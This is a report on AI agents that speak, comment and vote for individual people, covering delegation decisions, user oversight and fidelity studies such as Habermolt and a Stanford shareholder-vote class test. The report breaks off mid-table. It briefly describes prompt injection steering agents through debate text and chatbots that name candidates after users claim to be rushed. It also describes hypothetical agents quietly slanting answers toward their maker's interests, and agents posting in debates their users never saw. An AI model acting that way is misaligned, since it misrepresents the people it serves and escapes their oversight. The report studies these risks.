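# Human oversight of AI agents that speak, comment and vote on a person's behalf

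## What AI representatives are and where they are used

An AI representative is an AI agent that speaks, submits documents or votes for one identified person. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that can carry out actions such as sending a form as well as answer questions. A resident might use a representative to give her view to a council consultation while she is at work, and a small shareholder might use one to vote at forty companies whose papers he will never read. The argument for AI representatives is the same as the argument for parliaments: people cannot attend every decision that affects them, so someone has to attend in their place. Unlike in a parliament, everybody could have their own representative, and it would be software, which may misinterpret what its owner wants and repeat the mistake in fifty places before anybody checks.

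In this report, the user is the person in whose name the agent acts. The law calls this person the principal. The mandate is what the user has authorised the agent to do, on which topics, for how long and within what limits. The profile is the stored description of the user's views that the agent works from. It can range from a line of demographic facts to pages of interview notes. The receiving body is the agency, platform, company or assembly that the agent's statement or vote goes to. Fidelity is how closely the agent's words or votes match how the user would have spoken or voted.

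It matters that an AI representative has one identified user, because otherwise there is no single person who can say that the agent has their views wrong. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) builds agents for individual citizens and for whole Swiss parties, and notes that the two pose different problems. One can compare a citizen's agent with the preferences that the citizen has expressed, while a party's agent has to combine the views of members who disagree.

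Fidelity also depends on an old distinction between a delegate, which does what the user would do, and a trustee, which does what it judges to be in the user's interest. Suppose a user has opposed every new tax for twenty years, and the next measure is a small levy to repair the flood wall behind her house. A delegate would probably vote no, while a trustee would probably vote yes. The delegate is much easier to check, because one can ask the user how she would vote and compare. A trustee that departs from her answer may be doing its job, so she needs another way to find out whether its judgement is good.

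Some proposals mix the two roles. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) wants every citizen to have an agent that votes on each piece of legislation according to its owner's preferences, which makes it a delegate. But Lavi also compares this to hiring a lawyer for expertise, and a good lawyer does more than repeat the client's opinions. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, cite a looser standard from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, under which an agent represents someone if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. An agent could meet this standard while putting its user's view quite badly, so the standard seems too weak when the statement carries the user's name.

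### Four roles

How much a user needs to check depends mostly on how much the user has delegated. An AI adviser gives information or a recommendation, and the user acts. A drafter writes a message, such as a letter, which the user reads and sends. A speaker sends the message for the user, possibly while the user is away. A voter casts a vote that the receiving body counts.

Strictly speaking, the adviser is not a representative, because nothing leaves the conversation in the user's name. The drafter is a borderline case that depends on the user's habits: a person who sends thirty letters without reading them is using the drafter as a speaker without noticing. The step from speaker to voter is larger than it looks. Other people can question the reasons given in even a clumsy statement, and the user can add to it later, but a vote comes without reasons and, under many procedures, cannot be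 taken back.

People may also move gradually from one role to the next without choosing to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts with an assistant that suggests donations and candidates. It then describes a hypothetical assistant that consults the user on a ballot question only when her past behaviour does not make her position clear. The software would then determine the limits of its own mandate, based on the level of confidence its makers chose to count as "clear".

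### The path of one statement

Suppose a resident wants a bus lane on her street, but only if the loading bays outside the shops stay. Her agent interviews her and summarizes her views in her profile. If the summary is just "supports bus lanes", it omits her condition, and everything the agent does afterwards is based on a view she does not hold. This can happen through simple misunderstanding, without any attack.

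When a consultation about the street opens, the agent uses the profile to form an opinion on it. On Habermolt, a public web platform where agents deliberate for absent users, an agent can do this on a timer and join any open debate its notes seem to cover, even if the user doesn't know the debate exists. To write a sensible contribution, the agent has to read what other people have written, which gives them a way to steer it. A crude way to do this is prompt injection, in which someone places text in that material that the agent treats as an instruction. The underlying language model may also be biased, which shifts every user's opinion in the same direction when the agent writes it.

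When an agent submits a comment to a council in a resident's name, the council cannot tell from the text whether the resident authorised the agent, authorised it for this topic, or has ever heard of it. If the resident did not authorise the comment, both are harmed, because the resident appears to hold an opinion that somebody else supplied and the council believes that it has heard from a resident.

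The receiving body next combines what it has received. Some bodies count comments for and against. On Habermolt each agent also ranks a pool of candidate statements, some of them written by other agents, and the platform picks one winner by the Schulze method. The method compares every pair of statements by how many agents rank one above the other, and a statement that beats all its rivals wins. If the results run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and ranks the statement with the stronger chains higher. The resident's agent has now voted as well as spoken, on texts that she has not seen, and this matters more to her than the arithmetic. If nobody keeps the profile, the opinion and the ranking as they stood that day, she cannot find out what her agent supported in her name or prove it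 to the council.

In the last step, which is the easiest to leave out, she reads the opinion the agent submitted, sees that the loading bays are missing and corrects it. This correction applies to only one street. Unless she also corrects the profile, the agent will repeat the error in the next consultation. If the council has already acted on the result, her correction may not change anything on that one street either.

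### Augmented democracy

The idea predates the software that could carry it out. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, recounts in *Augmented Democracy* that he proposed it to friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago on 11 January 2018. He also presented it at TED2018. He wanted each citizen to have a "digital twin", a software model that would predict how that person would vote on every bill before the legislature. The twin would learn from questionnaires, the user's corrections and, if the user agreed, reading and shopping habits. Users would each have their own data store and choose the prediction algorithm from an open market.

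Hidalgo argued that another voting website would not help, because people already had the means to vote but lacked the time and attention. Decide Madrid let residents allocate 30 million euros in one round, yet most proposals drew a few dozen votes or fewer. Chile's Senador Virtual had put senate bills to the public for over a decade and collected a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo acknowledged that the technology was "not yet ready" and gave the example that his Alexa could not follow song requests in his native Spanish.

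Language models removed much of that obstacle. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, give three reasons: the models are easy to use, they work directly with ordinary language, which is how both bills and opinions are expressed, and many competing firms supply them, so a user who distrusts one can switch. They also tested models on 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. After training on half of the participants, the best model correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT, an older, smaller language model, predicted 50.8%.

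That is good evidence that language models had made the project practical, but rather weak evidence that they can represent a particular person. The model was given facts about the tested people, such as age, education and political leaning, but none of their own choices, so it predicted what someone of that description would probably choose.

### What people use at the end of 2026

Surveys have mostly measured the use of AI as an adviser, where voters ask a chatbot about their ballot. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. One Dutch citizen in ten planned to use chatbot voting advice for the parliamentary election of October 2025.

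The American figures are harder to reconcile. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of adults said they were asking chatbots about the elections, based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 people. Of that group, 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. But AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information. The wording may explain some of the gap, since Pew asked about chatbots and the 2026 elections, while "AI tools" could include the summaries that search engines now show above their results. A Yale study found that 36% of participants asked for help in choosing a candidate, but as Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* points out, it recruited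 only people who use chatbots every week, so Pew's 3% is the safer guide to the electorate.

Chatbots appeal to some voters as a way to get through long ballots. *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The New Republic reported that Claude helped another Californian narrow 61 candidates for governor to two, and that he finished the whole ballot in half an hour.

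Whether a chatbot will name a candidate depends heavily on how the user asks. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) tested five chatbots. All five declined at first, but four gave lists of candidates within two or three prompts, mostly after the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. In the Yale conversations, once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate 79% of the time and Claude 40%.

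Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent set questions through volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts. Its preliminary analysis, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), found that the chatbot named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the November midterms and in 34 of 616 the week after. The most likely reason these results differ so much from Yale's 79% is that Yale's participants could respond to the chatbot's answers. A chatbot's refusal to answer a set question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do ten minutes into a conversation.

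The advice is also sometimes inaccurate. NPR reports on a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of the tests used a programming interface where Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared it with the ordinary web version and found similar results.

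Advocacy campaigns use AI to draft comments to public agencies under supporters' names. In one case, questions arose over whether the people named on comments to Southern California's air regulator had authorized them.

Agents that speak for a person are rarer. The better-known deliberation platforms use software to mediate between people who take part themselves. On Polis, participants write short comments and vote on each other's. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) lists Polis as in use in Taiwan, Singapore and Finland. The Habermas Machine drafts consensus statements from opinions that people have written themselves. On Habermolt, an agent does take part in the person's place, but the platform had 159 agents by May 2026, far fewer than the number of people asking chatbots about their ballots.

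AI agents have begun to vote in private bodies. In shareholder voting, JPMorgan uses an AI tool called Proxy IQ for the shares it manages. The tool's user is the firm, which in turn acts for the clients whose money is at stake. AI delegates have also appeared in decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies that run on self-executing programs on a blockchain and whose members typically vote with tokens. An agent can easily vote in such a body because the program checks that the right cryptographic key signed the vote but cannot detect whether a person looked at it first.

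Even enthusiasts treat AI voting in public elections as a proposal for the future. Hidalgo asked only for unofficial trials with no bearing on policy. Lavi accepts the word "speculative" for a legislature of bots. The excerpt in AI Frontiers uses the words "Far more speculatively" to introduce the idea that voters might authorise an AI proxy to vote for them. Reports from the midterms describe AI giving advice, with the voter still marking the ballot. Erikson reports that in March 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from telling people how to vote.

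## Deciding what to delegate

A user first has to decide which acts to delegate to an AI representative. This depends on the act as well as the agent, because an agent good enough to post on a neighbourhood forum may be far from good enough to vote.

### Conditions for trust

In a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders broadly support political proxies but name three things that would ruin one. The agent might misunderstand the user or misrepresent a ballot question. It might lean towards the views of somebody else, such as the company that built it, or somebody might hack it. The corresponding conditions are fidelity, loyalty and resistance to manipulation.

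A high fidelity score does not show that an agent is loyal to its user. An agent could match its user's answers on ninety-nine questions, slant its answer to the hundredth, about regulating the agent's maker, and still have an excellent average. To test loyalty, the user has to check the agent's answers on topics where the maker or the platform has something to gain.

Even a faithful, loyal and secure agent needs a clear mandate. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a narrow one. They let an agent say what its user would probably think of a proposal, but instructed it not to accept or reject the proposal for her or attribute to her a view she had not expressed.

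The user also needs to be able to check a record of what the agent did, and to correct the agent or end its mandate. Low and Duys argue in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that earlier "digital twin" proposals gave the person no chance to step in and correct the twin. This is true of twins that researchers build from a single survey, but a little unfair to Hidalgo, whose twin was supposed to learn from its user's corrections.

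Finally, the agent should have no more influence than other people or their agents. This condition mainly protects everyone else. A user whose agent gets more than its share of attention has little reason to complain, so the body that receives the agent's input has to check for this.

### Three questions about the act

An agent will rarely meet every condition completely, so the user must decide how much of a shortfall she can accept. In most cases, she can decide by asking how much is at stake in the act, whether she can undo it, and whether she can check it.

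If the user cannot find out what the agent did in her name, she should do the act herself and use the agent only for advice. If she can check the act but cannot undo it, she has to check it beforehand, so the agent drafts and she approves. If she can both check and undo it, the agent can act alone and she can review the results later.

She should then use the stakes to decide how soon and how closely to check an act. When the stakes are high, she should approve even a reversible act in advance, because other people may rely on a mistake before she withdraws it. She should also include everything else the agent will do from the same profile when judging the stakes.

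| Act | What is at stake | Can the user undo it? | Can she check it? | Role for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a forum | Usually little | Yes, if the platform allows edits | Yes | Speaker, with later review |
| Comment on a regulation | Her name on file, and some influence on the rule | Perhaps, until the agency decides | Yes, before sending | Drafter |
| Shareholder vote | Depends on the holding and the motion | Usually, until voting closes | Yes, if she receives a record of the vote | Voter, under written instructions |
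| Public election | Who governs | No | No | Adviser |

Habermolt users can rewrite or withdraw an opinion at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the group's result, so an opinion there is about as reversible as a public statement can be. But this only helps users who go back to check their opinions, and Low and colleagues found that just 8 of 91 users had ever revised one. A user who knows she will never check should treat each opinion as irreversible and approve it before her agent posts it.

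A comment on a regulation is different because the agency may act on it before she notices an error, while reading a page of text before it goes out takes her a few minutes. She might also ask whether the comment is worth sending. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that agencies already struggle to find useful information in huge numbers of often duplicate comments, and an agent can add another generic one in seconds. The agency is more likely to need to know how the rule would affect her bakery, and she is the person who can tell whether the draft describes that correctly.

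Shareholder votes suit delegation. Similar motions come up at company after company, so a user can write her instructions in advance (against executive pay rises above a certain size, say) and later compare them with a list of the agent's votes. She can vote on unusual cases, such as a takeover, herself. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers a human alternative, investor assemblies, in which randomly selected investors would advise asset managers on conflicts between returns and other values, but objects that these would take up a lot of the participants' time and that nobody knows how accurately they would represent investors.

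A voter in a public election cannot take back her vote. Because the ballot is secret, she also could not confirm how an agent had voted for her, even if the law allowed it to vote. She can still take an agent's advice, since she can check its claims elsewhere and she marks the ballot herself.

### The case for delegating

Schneier and Sanders argue that direct democracy is crude because most ballot measures offer only a yes or a no. A popular idea can fail because its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may wait years for another attempt. Legislators can amend a bill and vote again, but voters are too numerous and too busy to do the same. If everyone had a good agent, officials could consult voters often and offer them many options, and ballots could have hundreds of items. Less affluent people, who often vote less, and minorities that lose in every district might gain the most.

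They also argue that this would not be very strange, since people already leave most decisions to institutions they cannot inspect. The comparison is limited because, as they acknowledge, people put up with those institutions in the belief that they can intervene when it matters, for instance by voting officials out. Users can intervene with an agent by correcting it or revoking its authority, and a user who can do neither is worse off than an ordinary constituent.

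One objection is that the agent will extrapolate badly from one kind of question to another. Schneier and Sanders reply that it can guess the user's answer to a new question, real or invented, and then ask her. If the guess is wrong, the agent learns to consult her more often, and she learns how far to rely on it. This is a good reply because it lets the user measure the agent's fidelity herself. It works less well on subjects she has never considered. If she has no view on water rights, for example, her answer will also be a guess, so a match is only weak evidence that the agent represents her well.

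Others doubt that more frequent votes would improve democracy. The political scientist David Altman values citizens' initiatives as "safety valves", but in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) he warns that AI will make them cheaper and more frequent while weakening the deliberation that makes them legitimate. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI system drafts a harsh immigration law, organises the signatures in days and fills online debate with invented citizens, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. Altman is writing about campaigns, but the invented citizens would also be a problem for personal agents that read the debate. Schneier and Sanders hope instead that better information about what people want will lead to more stable policy, but nobody has yet run the systems that either forecast describes.

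Low and Duys make a more modest case, which I think is also the harder one to answer.

Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most of the tenants are elsewhere. Citizens' assemblies involve a few dozen people at a time and take up several of their weekends. AI mediators can handle far more people, but only those who turn up. A person who will not be there can have either an agent or no representation, so it is unfair to compare the agent with full participation. Low and Duys do not propose to replace anyone who already attends.

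People who are too busy to attend may also be too busy to check their agents. Low and Duys accept that an agent whose user never returns ends up reflecting the firm that built the underlying model. There are signs of this on Habermolt. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Across the platform, unprompted opinions had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic (1 would mean that the texts were effectively identical in meaning). This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from interviews and varied opinions do not necessarily reflect users' views faithfully.

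Low and Duys reply that developers should teach agents to recognise when they are guessing, and that people will come back if the decisions matter enough. Until then, a generic opinion given in an absent tenant's name may mislead the committee more than no opinion would.

Whether delegating to an agent helps also depends on why people are absent. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,040 people, 48.7% said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. An agent can save these people time, but that does not address their doubt that taking part would make a difference.

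### The case against

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support deliberation but object to it taking a citizen's place. They argue mainly that deliberation changes the people who take part. Participants learn facts, reach more considered positions, become less hostile to opponents and grow more willing to accept results they dislike. A user who sends an agent in her place can get a result from it, but she does not go through these changes.

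They set out four principles: AI should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and support active citizenship without replacing it. In practice, software may translate, summarise or ask questions, while people form the opinions and draw the conclusions. In one experiment they cite, an AI system asked people to give the arguments for their own position and supplied no information itself. Extreme positions became less common, and participants felt as much in control as before.

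In experiments by Mooers and colleagues, delegating votes produced worse results than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge potential delegates, and delegation concentrated influence. The experiments studied liquid democracy, where a voter can pass her vote to another person, who can pass it on again. AI representatives do not collect votes in this way, because each has one user. But judging the delegate is still difficult, and if most agents run on the same few models, influence may concentrate in the companies that make those models.

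Low and Duys would answer that deliberation benefits only the people who take part. Enríquez and colleagues would use translation, simpler language and good summaries to help more people take part. So the disagreement is partly about how many absent people would participate if it were easier, which nobody has established. Where they would, helping them participate seems better than having an agent replace them.

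Another objection would remain however much the technology improved. Learning what somebody would prefer, as Low and Duys put it, is very different from having a mandate to act for her. A husband who can predict his wife's vote in every election still has no right to cast it. Low and Duys largely concede the point and say, correctly it seems, that agents will need new technical and social infrastructure before they can act responsibly for anyone.

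According to this objection, predicting votes also does little to make a decision legitimate. Legitimacy depends largely on whether the losers accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 181 online participants. An AI interviewer asked them about their lives and their views on work, and a model predicted their support for several policies. Participants also voted on each policy themselves. Some then explored a map of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them, and could dispute the model's prediction of their own position.

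All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, yet those who used the map considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust. They did not become consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. The experiment supports using predictions to explain people to one another. It did not test whether people on the losing side would accept a result decided by agents' votes, because participants cast their own votes.

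Another worry is that civic skills will decay, which Schneier and Sanders, despite their optimism, consider the most basic concern. People form political preferences by learning and arguing, so an agent cannot find them ready-made. A user who lets agents argue and then reads the result may come to accept the agent's version of her views as her own. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs adds in *An Ethical Grey Zone* (Carnegie Council, 2024) that when only digital twins deliberate, society loses the dialogue that strengthens its social fabric.

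Schneier and Sanders reply that it depends on the skill. Few people regret forgetting how to drive a horse and buggy, but a public that had forgotten how to govern itself would be in trouble, so perhaps AI should help people deliberate and do nothing more. Low and Duys point to tools that let people practise finding consensus, but the people who choose to use them are probably not the ones at risk. Enríquez and colleagues would build the protection into the assistant by having it offer several options instead of one recommendation and by deliberately making it harder to use. The danger also varies from person to person. Someone who used to go to council meetings every month may lose more by sending an agent than someone who has never been to one.

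### The pluralistic agents experiments

Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested several of these claims in a November 2026 study. Their "pluralistic agents" are AI representatives that discuss AI policy on behalf of individual people. The hope is that such agents could contribute to discussions the public usually can't join because they require technical training or involve confidential information.

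In the first experiment, a language model played invented people, or personas, in place of human participants. An agent interviewed each persona and then joined a group discussion. After every round, another AI system, the Policy Writer, redrafted the policy. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the groups agreed so readily that all of them finished at the earliest permitted round. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which each group divided a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for example, spending on limits to government surveillance left less for giving people ownership of their data.

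They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the persona had wanted. If the persona gives the four priorities p₁ to p₄ per cent and the group gives them g₁ to g₄, then

similarity = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

Suppose a persona wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

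Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence when their personas included instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models, and those on Mistral Large had the least. Instructing an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference to its influence.

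The sizes of these effects come from a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 deliberations, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. The final budget was 6.2 points closer to a persona's wishes when its agent took part. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent take part. Speaking last instead of first added 1.75 points, and the best Gemini model beat the weakest by 1.28 points.

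The advantage that longer messages give an agent is a serious problem for equal influence. A user can lengthen her agent's messages with one instruction, and if everybody does so, the advantage disappears and the discussion becomes harder to read. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested this.

The human experiment had 746 participants, all Americans recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. People who failed an attention check were excluded. Participants went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent asked for their views, followed up with two questions and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each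 process from 1 to 10. The average was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

According to the study's summary, agents "recovered" 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures. The table gives each difference as an effect size, meaning its size relative to how widely people's ratings vary. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

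| Measure | Agent above single AI | Direct participation above single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% (82% before rounding) |

The headline uses the most favourable satisfaction measure. When people compared the three processes directly, the figure was about 58%. The fairness result is stronger, since the researchers found no significant difference between having an agent and taking part directly. However, the remaining difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.12, and 0.12 would be a large part of the 0.30 gap.

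The main limit is that every other discussant was an AI persona. People who took part directly were the only human in a chat with four bots and the Policy Writer, and some participants found it hard to keep up. When the researchers asked how an agent would compare with a discussion among humans, opinions split 50-50, but nobody in the study had experienced such a discussion. Low and Duys's argument also needs a comparison with a process that leaves the person out altogether, and none of the three did. Enríquez and colleagues would also object to using satisfaction as the measure, because people may be more satisfied with a process that flatters them than with one that makes them think.

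Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but their judgements of accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. This suggests that making agents more accurate would not be enough to remove that preference. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked having an agent more, relative to speaking themselves, so users may well choose the settings that give their agents extra influence. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

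The study also offers limited evidence on whether delegation stops people from thinking. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 points after sending an agent. Their opinions evidently still changed when they used an agent, but people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a single session cannot show the effects of years of delegation.

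### What people say they would delegate

When asked in general terms, most American adults oppose AI recommending how people should vote. In April, YouGov asked 1,082 adults what AI tools should be allowed to do (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026). Only 8% would allow voting recommendations and 73% would not, close to the 76% who would forbid instructions for making weapons. More would allow investment advice (39%). YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results* shows 11% for and 73% against voting recommendations.

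People seem to object more to AI that makes decisions than to AI in general. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people wanted AI to improve their own ability to take part in civic life and were generally unsure about AI that makes decisions for them. Similarly, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. People also use AI for politics less than headlines suggest. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 people, 56% said they never used chatbots for political information.

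Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) appears to suggest the opposite. It found that 41% of likely American voters under 40 would take power from most lawmakers and give an AI system control over the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed and 10% unsure. Rasmussen ran the survey with a centre at the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group. The question described one system governing everybody, so respondents who said yes may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than a wish for an AI that represents them personally.

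People who have tried an agent may view it more favourably than these polls would predict, judging by the rating of 6.9 out of 10 in Anthis and colleagues' experiment. But the participants had signed up for online studies, the budgets they discussed had no real consequences, and those who already used and liked AI gave higher ratings.

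## Testing whether the agent knows the user's views

A user can test how well an agent knows her views before it acts for her. She answers a set of real questions, such as motions that shareholders have voted on, and hides her answers from the agent. The agent interviews her and writes its profile of her. It then answers the same questions from the profile, and she counts how many of its answers match hers.

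The user has to answer the questions before she sees the agent's answers, because they may influence hers, especially on subjects she has never thought about. Each question can also be used only once. When she corrects the agent on a question it got wrong, her answer goes into the profile, so she would learn nothing by asking the same question in the next round.

This rule is easy to break by accident. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes writing instructions to make a model vote like ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes in wording shifted the score noticeably. Hall seems to have settled on the wording by trying it on the same 35 proposals, in which case 90% probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

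A match rate also needs a baseline. If the user answers the questions again a month later, some of her answers will change, and an agent can hardly match her more often than she matches herself. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which AI models of some 2,000 people scored 72%, which was 88% of what the people scored against their own earlier answers. That puts the people's own score at about 82%.

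She can also ask the same model the questions without giving it her profile. If it matches 14 of her 20 answers without the profile and her agent matches 15, the agent's 75% score may look good, but the interview has added almost nothing to its accuracy.

She should also put each question to the agent several times, because an agent that matches her view only some of the time has not learned it. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that analysts asked AI models identical questions about contested shareholder votes at different times and places. In 38% of the contests, a single model changed its vote at least once.

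### Two definitions of fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of questions on which the agent's vote matches the user's. It suits yes-or-no votes but not written statements, because two people can put the same view in quite different words.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that requiring an agent to copy a person's responses is too strict a test, because much of what she writes, such as her turns of phrase, has no effect on what the group decides. The paper argues that the test is also too lenient, because a small error in one reply can lead to larger ones later in the discussion. Its looser standard is that the group's decision should be as good for everyone, by their own preferences, as it would have been with the person there.

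In symbols, they measure

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with the person, E[Q(ω)] with the agent ).

Here ω is the group's decision, and τ is the procedure that produces it, such as a majority vote. Q is the decision's value to each participant, E is the average over the possible outcomes, and L measures the gap between the two results. The score is the maximum gap, so the agent has to do well even under the least favourable procedure and set of values considered, and a perfect representative scores zero.

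Researchers tested whether models could stand in for participants in 1,662 online discussions, in which groups of three to five British people wrote opinions on a political question. In the original discussions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms instead, then compared the revised statements, using a separate model to estimate how much each participant would agree with them. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all with the trained models, but clearly fell with untrained ones.

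The task was fairly easy for the agents, since each had already read its participant's own opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human approval would be a more reliable basis than a model's estimate. They also say they meant the agents for simulations, not as substitutes for accountable people.

A more basic problem for a user is that the outcome test can miss a bad agent wherever one person has little influence. When the researchers replaced only one participant's criticism, a second AI judge saw little difference between good and bad agents, probably because the mediator tended to ignore outlying comments. In a referendum with 10,000 voters, an agent could vote against its user every time and almost never change the result, so it would look nearly perfect on the outcome test. The formal definition avoids this only if the procedures under consideration include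 one in which the user's vote decides the result. A user is therefore better off first counting how often the agent's choices match her own, and adding the outcome test when the agent will have to negotiate.

### The Stanford class test

Hall tried the held-back-question test with a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, *Training AI to Govern for Us*, 2026). Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. In class, each student talked to an agent about how to vote, and the system copied the student's stored answers word for word into the agent's instructions. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

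On average, the agents matched their students 62% of the time, against the 50% that Hall and his co-authors would expect from guessing. They call this "hardly impressive", and 50% may be too low a baseline. If 70% of the students had supported every proposal, an agent that ignored its student and always voted yes would have averaged 70%. The article does not give the split on each proposal, so the interviews may have added less than twelve points, or nothing.

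Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals. One student began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about. After answering around twenty questions, she noticed that most of them covered what she had already written. She then asked the agent for ten quick questions likely to be hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a handful of questions, but he told the agent to challenge his replies and see whether he could defend them. He also responded to the agent's occasional summaries of what it had learned.

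Other students tried different methods:

- One gave just five answers, each of them long, with the rule he wanted the agent to apply, the evidence it should use and the exceptions. His rule on emissions also covered deforestation, for example, but not environmental and social investing in general.
- Another let the agent choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on things he had not mentioned. It suggested that he wanted transparency without restrictions, which was right, though he had never put it that way.
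- A third had the agent read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" for her from them.

Hall and his co-authors think hard questions and argument are a promising way to train agents, but say the methods need repeated tests. Two students are a very small sample, and both successes might have other explanations. Some people are easier to predict, such as a student who opposes every shareholder proposal. The students had also seen the ten proposals before the interviews, so they could have steered the conversation towards them without meaning to.

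The article puts the chance of two perfect scores at "something like a 1 in 4,600" if the agents had been flipping coins. A coin gets ten out of ten with probability p = 1/1,024, so the chance that at least two of N agents do so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹.

For all thirty students, this comes to about 1 in 2,450. For 22 agents it comes to 1 in 4,600, so perhaps the class scored only that many, but the article does not give the number.

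The average agent did better than a coin, so coin flips are a poor comparison. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching on each proposal, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.62¹⁰, or about 1 in 119, and roughly 1 in 69 classes of 22 would have two or more perfect scores. That is still rare enough to suggest that some agents really were better than others, but it is much weaker evidence than the 1 in 4,600 for coin flips.

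### How many questions a user needs

Ten questions are too few to justify much trust in an agent. If it matches its user's answers on nine of them, its true rate of agreement over all questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. An agent with a true rate at the lower end of that range would match nine or more answers in ten only 2.5% of the time. The table shows how slowly the range narrows as more questions are added, if the agent keeps matching 90% of the user's answers.

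| Matches | 95% interval for the true rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
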